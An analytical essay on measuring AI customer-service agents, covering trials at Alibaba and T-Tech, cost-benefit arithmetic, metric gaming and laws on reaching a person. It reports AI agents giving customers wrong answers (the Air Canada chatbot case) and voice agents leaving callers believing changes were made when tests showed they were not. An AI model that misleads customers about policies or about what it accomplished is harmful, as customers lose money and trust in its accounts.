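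The 45% includes customers who stopped replying, because a session counts as automated once a time limit passes, and anything the customer writes later starts a new session. The staff-time figure avoids this problem by adding up all the time staff spent on each customer. The assessors judged conversations, which can look correct even when the customer's problem isn't solved, and the published results include neither customer ratings nor repeat contacts. The trial therefore shows that automation greatly reduced staff time with no visible loss of quality, but not whether customers got what they needed.

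The saving also depends on what the AI replaces. In a 32-day test with 77,000 customers per group, T-Tech compared the same approach with its existing scripted chatbot, and staff time fell by 16%. A company that already has a working chatbot should expect a saving closer to 16% than to 39%.

T-Tech's newer agent for questions about its referral programme, discussed earlier for its repeat rates, was also compared with a scripted bot. Stoianov and colleagues report that the share of conversations closed without staff rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and staff time per customer fell by 30%. Reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's. The agent could look up customers' records but not change them.

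Customers asked for a person about equally often, in 11.7% of conversations with the new agent and 11.8% with the old bot. Most of the extra automation must therefore have come from the new agent handing over fewer customers who hadn't asked. Combined with fewer errors and fewer repeats, this suggests that it answered more questions rather than just keeping more customers from reaching a person. Its average rating was slightly lower, at 4.38 against 4.45, but the difference could be due to chance.

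After the launch, weekly ratings averaged about 4.1, and reviewers found errors in 12% of conversations. Stoianov and colleagues warn that the mix of questions and the samples may have changed, so these figures aren't comparable with the trial's. Without a holdout group, T-Tech can't tell whether the agent got worse or the questions got harder.

### Complaints, sales and debts

Before language models, voice AI replaced phone menus with software that recognised spoken requests. *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examined its introduction at a large telecommunications company. Calls became longer, but customers complained less. The 2020 working paper found no significant rise in requests to speak to a person, while the version published in 2023 found a temporary rise.

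Complaints fell immediately for simple requests, and fell for complex ones as customers learned to use the system. When the software failed to recognise what a caller had said, both complaints and requests for staff rose. Calls became longer, so a company that judged the system by call length would have called it a failure, even though the extra time was spent with a machine and customers complained less. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so those failures probably do less harm now.

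Online shops have tested how AI chat affects purchases, which are easier to measure than solved problems. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments at a large cross-border retail platform in 2023 and 2024. Across seven uses of generative AI, including customer service, the effect on sales ranged from nothing to a 16.3% increase. According to a summary by Tannenbaum (2026) in *Selling in the Wild*, the largest gain came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought, compared with no service. Returns and ratings didn't get worse.

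Tannenbaum's study compares an AI sales agent with human chat staff on 20 websites between May and September 2026. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those with the AI agent and 11.20% of those with a person went on to buy or book. Complaints and returns stayed within limits set in advance. Tannenbaum works for the company that makes the agent. The websites assigned visitors to a group at random, but the purchase rates cover only visitors who chose to chat, and the AI agent, which greets visitors first, may have attracted a different kind of person. The result is also about sales, and shoppers usually don't have a complaint to resolve.

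In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied debt collection calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, partly through a randomised experiment. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Replacing the AI with people after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later payments.

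Persuading someone to pay is a different task from finding a parcel, and a newer AI might be better at persuasion. But in the study, the first few days of contact affected behaviour a year later, so short trials could miss lasting effects. None of the customer service trials at Alibaba or T-Tech followed customers for close to that long.

### When customers can choose a person

Alibaba's customers didn't choose between the AI agent and a worker, but many companies offer a choice. Customers then have to weigh a quick start with a bot against the risk that it fails. If t is the time the bot takes, p is the chance that it settles the problem, and W is the time it takes to wait for a person and be served, the bot saves time on average when

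t + (1 − p) × W < W, or t < p × W

If a human agent takes ten minutes in total and the bot resolves 40% of problems, the bot is worth trying as long as it takes less than four minutes.

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, found that people choose the bot less often than this rule predicts. They first asked 400 people about recent experiences. Between 34% and 42% of chatbot users said the bot had settled their request, compared with 79% to 87% of those who had dealt with a person. In online experiments, participants then chose between two channels and actually had to wait, so they had a reason to take the choice seriously.

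The main obstacle was the possibility of a transfer. Participants avoided a channel that might pass them to a second stage, even when the researchers removed every mention of bots and people. They disliked both the uncertainty about how long it would take and the transfer itself. Calling the first stage a bot reduced its use further only when the waits were long. In experiments where research assistants played the live workers, the additional reluctance to use a bot was small but significant.

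More customers chose the bot when they were shown the average total time for each channel. More also chose it when it told them it couldn't handle a request instead of always suggesting an answer, but only when waits were short. Customers were also more willing to try the bot if they would wait less for a person after it failed. In Kagan and colleagues' model, these changes cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in moderately busy centres, though no company has tested that figure.

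Past failures also put customers off. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in Gartner's customer survey from early 2026, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot for their latest issue if the company had offered one, but only 7% had used one. Part of that gap exists because some companies had no chatbot. Only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, so a company that launches a poor one may get few people to return for a better version.

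Customers' past success with bots affects whether they choose one, so the fair comparison is again between all customers offered the bot and all those not offered it.

### Two explanations for Alibaba's lower ratings

Customers may have received equally good service from the AI agent but liked it less. The agent followed the same procedures as the workers, so it could offer the same refunds, and customers whose chats it finished alone came back no more often than matched customers. Wang and colleagues think the lower ratings probably reflect the way the AI communicates. In an example chat in their paper, a customer asks why a payment of 653 produced a refund of only 598. The AI first guesses that the question is about a closed transaction, and its next message only apologises.

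Lower satisfaction can still cost a company money. Satisfaction fell by 0.41 points, and Huang and Sudhir found that a change of about that size affected whether credit-card customers left. A shopping site's customers may respond differently.

The other explanation is that the AI solved fewer problems and the repeat rate did not show it. Suppose workers leave 50% of problems unsolved and 86% of those customers return, which gives Alibaba's repeat rate of 43%. If the AI leaves 56% unsolved but only 77% of those customers return, the repeat rate is still 43%. Customers who dislike the AI might well give up more often, since they would have to start with a bot again.

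Some customers may also not know their problem is unsolved. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested current voice agents on calls in which software played the customer. The software reported that it had got what it wanted on 2,072 calls, but 54% of those calls failed a check of the result. The agents nearly always verified the caller's identity, but they made the required account changes on only 55% of calls. Real callers may be harder to satisfy, but they can't see the company's records either. Someone who believes an agent has cancelled a subscription may not find out otherwise until the next bill, after a seven-day repeat period has ended.

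The trial can't show which explanation is right. The shared procedures support the first, but the possible rise in repeats on suitable chats means the second can't be dismissed. Alibaba could test them by taking random samples of suitable chats from both groups, checking the order records, and surveying the customers who never came back. If both groups had the same share of solved problems, the company would need to improve how the AI writes. If the AI's share were lower, it would need to improve what the AI does or give it fewer chats.

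## Adding up costs and benefits, including the customer's

Alibaba's AI agent made suitable chats shorter, but customers rated them lower. To decide whether the shorter chats are worth the lower ratings, a company has to express both changes in the same unit, usually money. The example of the 10,000 problems shows how, using invented prices.

### What the company saves on contacts

Suppose staff time costs $1 a minute. The average staff call lasted six minutes before the bot and lasts eight now, so the cost of a contact with a support worker has risen from $6 to $8. Each problem that reaches staff takes 1.25 contacts on average, since a fifth of contacts lead to another. The bot costs $1 for each of the 10,000 problems.

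cost before = 10,000 × 1.25 × $6 = $75,000

cost after = $10,000 + 5,500 × 1.25 × $8 = $65,000

The company saves $10,000. A manager who relies on the containment rate would multiply the 6,000 contained contacts by $6, subtract the fees and report a saving of $26,000. The two figures differ for these reasons:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 6,000 contained contacts at $6 | $36,000 |
| 1,500 customers who came back and reached staff | −$9,000 |
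| Repeat contacts that the other 4,500 would have made | +$6,750 |
| $2 more for each of the 6,875 remaining staff contacts | −$13,750 |
| Bot fees | −$10,000 |
| Actual saving | $10,000 |

The $13,750 doesn't mean that staff have become slower. If the 5,500 harder problems also took eight minutes per contact before the bot, the contacts it removed had cost only $3.56 each. A company can avoid overstating the savings by pricing each avoided contact at the usual handle time for that type of problem.

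The saving also depends on which costs the price of a contact includes. Ata and Kaşıkaralar put the average wage of a US call-centre worker at about $17 an hour. The bot frees 333 hours of staff time, worth $5,667 at that wage, so a company that saves only wages loses $4,333 after paying the fees. Using a price of $1 a minute means assuming that spending on supervisors, offices and software licences also falls, which may take a year or more. But call times can understate the cost of a contact. Timonen and colleagues note that their estimate of staff hours leaves out time spent writing up cases and consulting colleagues.

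The saving depends as much on the bot's fees as on wages. At $2 per conversation, one of Salesforce's prices, the bot would cost $20,000 and the saving would be zero.

### What lost customers cost

Suppose that 5% of the 900 customers who gave up then leave the company, and that each would have brought in $300 of future profit. The company loses 45 × $300 = $13,500, which turns its $10,000 saving into a loss of $3,500. This assumes that nobody gave up before the bot arrived. Changing any one of three assumptions can reverse the result:

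| Assumption | In the example | Company breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 900 who leave | 5% | 3.7% |
| Future profit per customer | $300 | $222 |
| Customers who gave up before the bot | 0 | 233 |

The last figure assumes that those 233 customers took as much staff time as everyone else. If they had hung up before reaching anyone, the break-even number would be 467. At the bank in Ata and Kaşıkaralar's study, fewer than 3% of calls ended with the caller hanging up. At that rate, fewer than 300 of the 10,000 problems here would end that way, so the number of customers who gave up before the bot was introduced could determine whether it breaks even. A company has to measure that number before launch because it can't reconstruct it later.

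The $300 is realistic for some businesses. Ata and Kaşıkaralar use a standard formula for a customer's future profit:

lifetime value = ρ × m ÷ (1 + δ − ρ)

Here m is the yearly profit from the customer, ρ is the chance that she stays another year, and δ is the discount rate, which reduces the value of later profits. With their figures for an ordinary bank customer (m = $75, ρ = 90% and δ = 12%), the value is $307. The credit-card customers whom Huang and Sudhir studied each brought in an average of $244 a year, or $1,624 over at most ten more years. At that value, losing seven customers would cost more than the bot saves.

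The 5% is harder to support. Ata and Kaşıkaralar start from a bank that loses 10% of its customers a year and from a 1995 survey in which a third of respondents gave failed service encounters as a reason for switching. They spread that loss over the 2.4 calls a year that each customer makes to staff:

0.10 × 1/3 ÷ 2.4 = 1.39 percentage points per call

If 1.39% of the 900 leave, the company loses about $3,750 and is still $6,250 ahead. But this calculation spreads the loss of customers over all calls, and only failed calls should drive customers away. Ata and Kaşıkaralar assume that 31% of calls leave the problem unsolved. Spreading the same loss over only those calls gives 4.5 percentage points, which would put the company about $2,100 behind. The true figure could be lower than 4.5 points, because some of the failures probably happened outside the call centre.

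Huang and Sudhir's evidence is stronger because chance largely determined which worker a caller reached. A one-point rise in satisfaction cut customer losses over 18 months by 2.3 percentage points on average and by 5.7 points among people disputing a charge. It had no clear effect among those asking about their balance, though the estimates for individual call types are imprecise.

Customers whose problems the bot solves may also leave if they find it less satisfying than dealing with a person. If the 3,600 customers in the example were 0.4 points less satisfied, about the fall Wang and colleagues measured at Alibaba, and reacted as the credit-card customers did, about 33 more would leave. That would cost the company roughly $10,000, its entire saving from the bot. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since bots mostly handle simple requests such as balance enquiries.

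Other customers stay but spend less. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, studied 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had taken longer than the app predicted. They estimate that a rider spends 5–10% less after one late trip if Uber doesn't apologise. This estimate is less certain than their results about apologies, because they randomised the apologies but not the late trips. Suppose the 2,400 customers whose problems the bot failed to solve spent 5% less for a year, and the company's $75 profit from each fell in proportion. The company would lose $9,000 in profit even if none of them left.

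Those results suggest that compensation can pay for itself, since an apology with a $5 coupon raised later spending by more than the coupon cost, and the gain was still detectable after three months. An apology without a coupon had little effect and sometimes reduced spending, and repeated apologies could make things worse. Uber knew which trips were late, but the company in the example can't tell from its logs which quiet customers gave up. Sending a $5 coupon to all 4,500 quiet customers could cost $22,500.

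### Liability for wrong answers

A company may also have to pay for what its bot tells customers. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, and the airline refused the refund.

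Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

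The decision has limited legal weight because it did not come from a court, as Business Law Today notes. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so a better-prepared company might have a stronger defence. Still, the PYMNTS trade article *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the ruling as the moment when companies' legal risk became clear.

Regulators can impose much larger costs. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplies it. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. For a company with a turnover of $100 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of $10,000, as much as the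 bot saves on 10,000 problems.

Ordinary mistakes cost the company far less than they cost its customers. Suppose the bot gives 60 people a wrong answer that costs each of them $50, and six of them get refunds. The company pays $300, and the other 54 customers lose $2,700 in total. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision over about C$650, and few people would wait that long over $50.

A bot can repeat a mistake to everyone who asks until somebody corrects it, whereas a worker who misremembers a rule misleads only her own callers. The CMA therefore tells companies to have people check an AI agent's work regularly. If a worker spends five minutes reading each of 120 contained conversations, the review adds $600 to the company's costs.

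### The customer's time

Ata and Kaşıkaralar value an ordinary bank customer's waiting time at $25 an hour, the average wage in US retail. To apply this to the example, suppose customers spend four minutes with the bot, and anyone who needs a worker waits four minutes in the queue for each contact.

| What became of the problem | Customers | Minutes before | Minutes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot solved it | 3,600 | 9.4 | 4 |
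| The bot handed it to a worker | 4,000 | 15 | 19 |
| The customer left, then came back | 1,500 | 15 | 19 |
| The customer gave up | 900 | 9.4 | 4 |

The 900 customers who gave up spent less time, but that is no benefit to them. Among the rest, the first group saved 327 hours and the two groups that reached staff lost 367, so customers lost 40 hours overall, worth $1,000. The 1,500 who came back also waited longer for a solution, perhaps by several days, and an hourly wage doesn't measure that delay.

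The result depends mostly on the length of the queue, and a bot helps customers more when waits are long. Customers break even when the wait for a worker is about four and a half minutes. At the US average of 74 seconds, they lose about 250 hours. With a 20-minute queue, they gain 1,160 hours, worth $29,000.

A company can't count the same staff hours as both a saving on wages and a shorter wait for customers. If it cuts staff as the number of calls falls, it saves money and the queue stays about as long as before. If it keeps the staff, customers wait less but the company saves little or nothing on wages. It can also cut some of the hours and keep the rest.

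### Benefits the example leaves out

So far the example includes only problems that customers would have brought to staff anyway. A bot also answers at night, and in languages that no worker on the shift speaks. Suppose it solves 500 more problems, for a fee of $1 each, for people who would never have got through to staff. If 5% of these customers would otherwise have left, the company keeps 25 customers worth $7,500. After the extra $500 in fees, its loss of $3,500 becomes a gain of $3,500.

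Easier service also brings in questions that customers would not have bothered to phone about. Campbell and Frei suggest this as one reason bank customers made more transactions in total after going online, since checking an account no longer required a trip or a queue. If the bot attracts 2,000 such questions and a fifth of them reach staff, they cost $2,000 in fees and $4,000 in staff time. Customers presumably ask these questions because the answers are useful to them, a benefit that a company looking only at costs would miss.

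Campbell and Frei also found that the bank later had a larger market share in areas where more of its customers used online banking, even after they accounted for its existing share. This suggests that easier access can eventually pay for the extra contacts.

Lower costs may also reduce prices, especially where competitors adopt similar software and have to match each other's prices. The gain per customer would be small. Customers at the bank Campbell and Frei studied called staff about 0.2 times a month. At that rate, the 12,500 staff contacts before the bot would be a year's calls from about 5,200 people. If the company passed on its full $10,000 saving, each of them would save less than $2 a year.

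### Who gains and who pays

Suppose each unsolved problem costs the customer $40, the price of a missing parcel. Without the 500 extra problems, the extra questions or any legal costs, the two sides' results are:

| | Company | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff contacts | +$20,000 | |
| Bot fees | −$10,000 | |
| 45 customers lost | −$13,500 | |
| Time | | −$1,000 |
| 900 problems left unsolved | | −$36,000 |
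| Total | −$3,500 | −$37,000 |

The 3,600 customers whose problems the bot solves gain about five minutes each, while the 900 who give up lose $40 each. An average over all 10,000 hides this difference. Solving the 500 extra problems would add $20,000 in benefits to customers, but those benefits would go to different people.

The company's result depends on whether customers can leave. If switching is so much trouble that none of the 900 leave, the company gains $10,000 and the customers still lose $37,000. The company might gain even more if some of the unsolved problems were refund claims it never had to pay.

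Suppose the company made it easier to reach a person, and all 900 did so. Serving them would cost about $4,000 at the old cost per contact. If 5% of them would otherwise have left, the company would gain $6,000 instead of losing $3,500, and customers would avoid $36,000 in losses. If none of them could leave, the change would still help customers but would cut the company's gain from $10,000 to $6,000.

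## Why companies drift toward cost measures after automating

The company in that example could reach opposite conclusions about whether its bot pays for itself, depending on whether it counts the 900 customers who gave up. Critics of automated service say that once the software is running, companies stop looking for such customers and judge it by the money it saves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a bill on access to support workers, says that chatbots save companies money but take up more of consumers' time. It quotes a 2024 survey of 594 consumers by Ori Faran's company, in which 57% thought businesses adopted AI assistants mainly to save money or eliminate jobs. The survey shows only what consumers believe about companies' motives.

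### How much evidence there is of a shift

No published study seems to have recorded which measures the same companies used before and after deploying AI. The closest evidence comes from surveys of managers, and much of it is about staffing.

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders. Only 21% said their organisations had cut support workers because of AI, and those cuts averaged 16.7% over 18 months. If all the surveyed organisations were the same size, that would be about 3.5% of their combined support staff. Another 45% reported a hiring freeze, which can shrink a team just as much. If 1% of workers leave each month and nobody replaces them, the team is 17% smaller after 18 months. Some leaders may not have counted this shrinkage as a cut because of AI, so the 21% could be too low.

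These figures don't show how companies judge their service. With or without staff cuts, a company can check carefully whether problems get solved or look only at containment. In the Execs In The Know survey, leaders tracked resolution rate for AI more often than any other measure, well ahead of cost per contact, which is evidence against the critics' view.

The same survey suggests how a company could drift without anyone deciding to. Far fewer leaders tracked ratings and resolution for self-service than for staffed channels. Suppose, roughly as in the survey, 86% of companies track these measures for contacts with staff and 50% track them for self-service, and all companies are the same size. If self-service grows from 10% to 60% of contacts, the share of contacts covered by these measures falls from 82% to 64%, even though no company has changed what it tracks.

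Concern about falling service quality long predates AI. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) cites a US customer satisfaction index for services that fell five points between 1994 and 2000, to 69.4%. Companies also treated call centres as cost centres long before they used chatbots. The evidence that AI makes managers abandon quality measures is therefore weak. It is more plausible that automation extends the old habit of managing for cost to contacts where companies measure quality less.

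### Savings show up before losses

The $10,000 that the company in the example saved on contacts appears in its accounts straight away, but the lost profit from the 45 customers who left is spread over years. Take Ata and Kaşıkaralar's ordinary bank customer, who brings in $75 a year and has a 90% chance of staying another year. In the first year after the launch, the 45 lost customers would have brought in

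45 × 0.90 × $75 = $3,038

The total passes $10,000 only in the fourth year. A manager who reports on the first year alone shows a gain of about $7,000.

The loss is also hard to detect. Suppose the 10,000 problems came from 10,000 different customers, and 10% of them leave in a normal year. Chance alone can easily move that total of 1,000 up or down by 60, so 45 extra departures would not stand out. Huang and Sudhir could measure such losses because they linked calls to individual accounts, which few service departments do.

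But a delay in results doesn't always favour cost-cutting. At the bank Campbell and Frei studied, online banking raised costs first and brought gains later, so a manager who looked only at the first year would have undervalued it.

### How a temporary shortage lowers the standard

Oliva and Sterman explain how service can get steadily worse without anyone choosing that. They start from three features of services. Staff produce a service while the customer is using it, so a company can't stockpile it for busy days. Its quality is hard to inspect. Most of its cost is labour, so cutting costs usually means cutting staff time.

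Oliva and Sterman built a formal model of a service operation and fitted it to a consumer-lending centre at a major UK bank, using its records, interviews and observation. When more work arrives than staff can handle, they can work overtime or spend less time on each customer. Overtime appears on the payroll, but shorter service looks like higher productivity, so managers may conclude that the centre needs fewer people. Staff and managers also come to regard the shorter time as normal. Oliva and Sterman found that temporary capacity shortages led in this way to a permanently lower standard of service and to lost revenue.

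The same process could follow the launch of a bot. In a hypothetical example, a support team takes 1,000 six-minute calls a day before the launch. Managers expect the bot to remove 100 of them and cut staff hours by 10%, but it removes only 40.

| | Calls a day | Staff hours | Minutes per call | Calls per staff hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bot | 1,000 | 100 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| After the launch | 960 | 90 | 5.6 | 10.7 |
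| A busy month | 1,056 | 90 | 5.1 | 11.7 |
| After the next staffing review | 960 | 82 | 5.1 | 11.7 |

After the launch, workers have to finish calls faster to keep up, and in the busy month they hurry more. When calls return to 960 a day, workers could go back to 5.6 minutes per call, but the planners use the latest handle time and find that 82 hours a day are enough. At the original six minutes, the team would need 96 hours, so it is 14 hours short every day, while the dashboard shows a 17% rise in productivity. If the hurried calls also lead to more repeat contacts, the shortage gets worse.

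When the queue for human staff grows, the people who configure an AI agent may set it to hand over fewer conversations. Containment then rises, which looks like an improvement in the software and a reason to employ fewer workers. No study has tested whether this happens.

Oliva and Sterman's data come from one lending centre, where a rushed conversation could lose the bank a loan. A parcel company may lose less from rushed calls, and those losses may be even harder to see, which would slow any correction.

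Some companies do seem to cut staff before the savings exist, as in the first step of the example. In Gibson's article, the Gartner analyst Kathy Ross describes a "cut fast, rehire later" trap, in which organisations reduce staff because of what they expect from AI, and the remaining workers can't cope when it falls short.

### Treating the measure as the goal

Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for a manager's tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found experimentally that paying people on a single measure of a goal strengthened this tendency, while paying them on several measures of the same goal weakened it. In a later experiment (2013), they found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy that the measures represented.

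A manager who surrogates reads 70% containment as 70% of customers helped, and so sees no conflict between raising containment and helping customers. In the multitask problem, by contrast, a worker on a speed bonus may know that callers are suffering. Ending the bonus might fix the multitask problem but leave surrogation in place. Vendors' labels probably make surrogation worse, since a manager reading a dashboard can easily forget that the customers counted as "resolved" include those who just went silent.

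This evidence comes from experiments, and nobody appears to have measured surrogation among contact-centre managers. Choosing resolution as the main measure doesn't protect managers from it if the software counts a problem as resolved when the customer stops replying.

### Budgets and fees based on contained contacts

A company usually has to justify buying a bot before it has any results. The easiest forecast to make is one based on containment, and in the example that forecast overstated the company's savings by $16,000.

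Suppose the manager who made the forecast has to meet it. At $1 a minute, the missing $16,000 equals 16,000 minutes of staff time, or 29% of the 55,000 minutes staff now spend on contacts. Calls that take eight minutes would have to take less than six. By misreading a containment rate, the company would have created the shortage that starts Oliva and Sterman's process.

Slow budget growth adds to the pressure. In the Gartner survey described at the start, AI spending rose by 38% and service budgets by 2%. If AI already takes more than about 5% of a company's service budget, growth at those rates means that spending on everything else, mostly staff, has to shrink.

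Vendors' fees also affect what managers watch, because a monthly invoice shows the finance department the number of resolutions, as the vendor defines them. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. Buyers avoid the fee in those cases, but Zendesk has a reason to design for fewer handovers. Zendesk also needs buyers to renew their contracts, which limits this incentive if buyers can tell when customers are badly served.

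### When a tiresome process is profitable

So far the company has made mistakes that it would correct if it saw the full cost. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a company that gains from bad service. The first person a customer reaches has little authority to pay compensation, so a customer who wants more has to take the claim to a higher level. Some customers give up because of the time and annoyance involved, which economists call a *hassle cost*, and the company pays out less.

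Suppose 1,000 customers are each owed a $40 refund that only the second level of support can approve. The amounts they would pay to avoid the effort of reaching it are spread evenly from $0 to $80. The 500 who would pay more than $40 give up, so they lose $20,000 and the company keeps it. The other 500 get their refunds but spend effort worth $20 each on average, or $10,000 in total. Customers are $30,000 worse off, while the company gains $20,000.

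Automation could make this policy cheaper to run, because calls that wear customers down cost the company far less when voice AI answers them. But assuming $300 of future profit per customer, the company only breaks even once 13% of the 500 customers who give up also take their business elsewhere, and it loses money if more do. An online shop might well lose that many, but a water company wouldn't. Obstacles can also deter false claims, which is a legitimate reason to have some, though they deter honest people with little time to spare too.

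The model shows that such a policy can be profitable, but not that companies adopt it on purpose. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish a company that designed the obstacles from one that never checked whether its bot could issue refunds, because in both cases customers who give up keep containment high and repeat contacts low.

### What limits the drift

Companies that give bad service lose customers to competitors where it is easy to leave, as the bank that Buell, Campbell and Frei studied found with its heavy users of self-service. This threat is weaker where customers learn how good the service is only after buying, as the woman with the missing parcel did. Reviews and reputation partly make up for this.

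Most companies also haven't replaced their staff. In Gartner's survey of 275 leaders, 71% were moving support workers into different roles within customer service, 39% were moving some to other parts of the business, and more than half had hired specialists to support AI. Gartner's analysts conclude that companies are mostly using AI to increase capacity and reshape work. That weakens the claim that companies care only about cost, although leaders may be reluctant to admit this in a survey.

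In the same survey, 7% of companies had rehired people after earlier cuts, as the payments company Klarna did, and 11% planned to within 18 months. Gartner sees this as early support for its prediction that half the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027, though the 7% may include some that cut staff for other reasons. Managers can notice a mistake and rehire, but the company then has to recruit and train people again, and it can't quickly replace the experience it lost.

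Keeping costs down is also a reasonable aim. Money spent on answering password questions by phone can't be spent on resolving disputed bills. A company that halves the cost of handling a simple problem has improved its service if the problem still gets solved. It can check this by tracking cost per solved problem rather than cost per contact.

### Measures and contracts that could counter it

A company can report each cost measure together with one that gets worse if the saving comes at customers' expense.

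| Cost measure | Report it with | What the second measure catches |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Share of problems solved after seven days, from order records and a survey | Customers who gave up |
| Handle time | Repeat rate over the same contacts | Calls that ended too early |
| Cost per contact | Cost per solved problem | Savings from splitting one problem into several contacts |
| Staff hours | Waiting time and abandonment among customers who ask for a person | Cuts made before the software was ready |

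The experiments on surrogation support using several measures, but pairing them doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. Staff at the insurer, for example, gamed the measures by logging off in quiet hours.

A company needs to protect its standard for how long a contact should take separately, because the process Oliva and Sterman describe depends on planners adopting recent performance as the new standard. It can base the standard on a sample of contacts in which the problem was solved, and change it only when a new sample supports the change. It can also wait to cut staff until the savings have lasted through a busy period, which is close to Ross's advice to treat cuts as the result of proven AI performance.

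Contracts can give vendors more incentive to solve problems. In the example, a vendor that charges $0.99 for each contained conversation would bill $5,940. If the contract cancelled the fee whenever the customer came back about the same problem within 30 days, through any channel, the bill would be $4,455, which would still include charges for the 900 people who gave up. If the company instead paid for the number of resolutions estimated from a survey of a random sample, and the estimate matched the true 3,600, the bill would be $3,564. Vendors would probably ask for a higher price per resolution. They could also fairly object that some customers come back because of the company's refund rules, which the software has to follow.

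### Laws that guarantee access to a person

Where customers can't leave and the company gains when they give up, better measures won't help, because the company has no reason to act on them. Legislators have responded by requiring companies to let customers reach a person.

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text. During business hours, customers must be able to ask for a support worker through a simple command, menu choice or spoken request. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. Once they are connected,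 it must try not to keep them on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The business also may not present a chatbot as a human.

The law is less strict than its 15-minute deadline suggests. A business meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply. Only public prosecutors can sue, for up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The deadline doesn't cover emails, web forms or voicemail. The law also exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, and phone and water services that comply with the state's service rules.

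Earlier versions of the California bill were stricter. The Reason Foundation's March testimony, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), opposed a five-minute limit as too rigid. The legislature later extended the limit to 15 minutes and added the good-faith wording. It also dropped a requirement that companies run a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach anyone. That process would have given them a record of failed attempts.

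In a 2026 letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots*, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that the bill would raise costs for businesses and consumers and might lower the quality of service. A drop in quality is plausible if companies don't hire more workers, because a team that has to answer within 15 minutes on its busiest day will be under pressure to shorten calls. The bill's sponsor, a district of the Communications Workers of America union, has its own interest in staffed service.

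Fifteen minutes may also be longer than most people will wait. In the survey that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only 16% of that group, or 13% of everyone asked, would wait 11 minutes or more. People may not do what they say in a survey, but a business could meet the deadline every time and still lose many of the customers who asked for help.

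Spain's rules go further. Law 10/2025, published in the official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) in December 2025, came into force on 28 December 2025 and gives companies until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026). It covers utilities, passenger transport, post, telecoms and finance, as well as large companies in other sectors, although sector rules take priority in telecoms and finance. *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a summary by the certification firm Kiwa, also describes the deadlines for complaints and the audits.

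| | California | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | On request at any point; 95% of requests answered in under three minutes on average |
| Long waits | Good-faith limit of 15 minutes on hold at a time, one hour in total | The company may not cut a customer off because the wait is long |
| Answering a complaint | No rule | A reasoned reply to every point, within 15 working days, or five for wrongful charges |
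| Checking compliance | Public prosecutors can sue | The company must prove that it complies, with yearly external audits |

The Spanish ban on cutting people off would stop a private company from hanging up on callers who had waited 70 minutes, as HMRC did. But the three-minute rule combines a percentage with an average, so it can allow long waits. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person, and 80 wait one minute, 15 wait 12 minutes and five wait an hour. The first 95 wait 2.7 minutes on average, so the company could argue that it complies, even though a fifth of its customers waited at least 12 minutes. A rule that each of the 95 must wait less than three minutes would prevent this.

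The European Union has no equivalent that covers every sector. Inside Privacy's *Transparency and Disclosure Obligations for AI Chatbots in Consumer Interactions* explains that companies can't make a chatbot the only way to contact them, but that consumers have no general right to speak to a person. It suggests that the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission had planned to propose in the third quarter of 2026, could create that right.

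All these rules govern access to a person more than whether the problem is resolved. The woman with the missing parcel didn't ask for a person until Friday and then waited 74 seconds, so the company would have met both the Californian and the Spanish limits without doing anything differently on Monday. A company can also comply by quickly connecting customers to workers who have no authority to issue a refund, the arrangement Dukes and Zhu describe.

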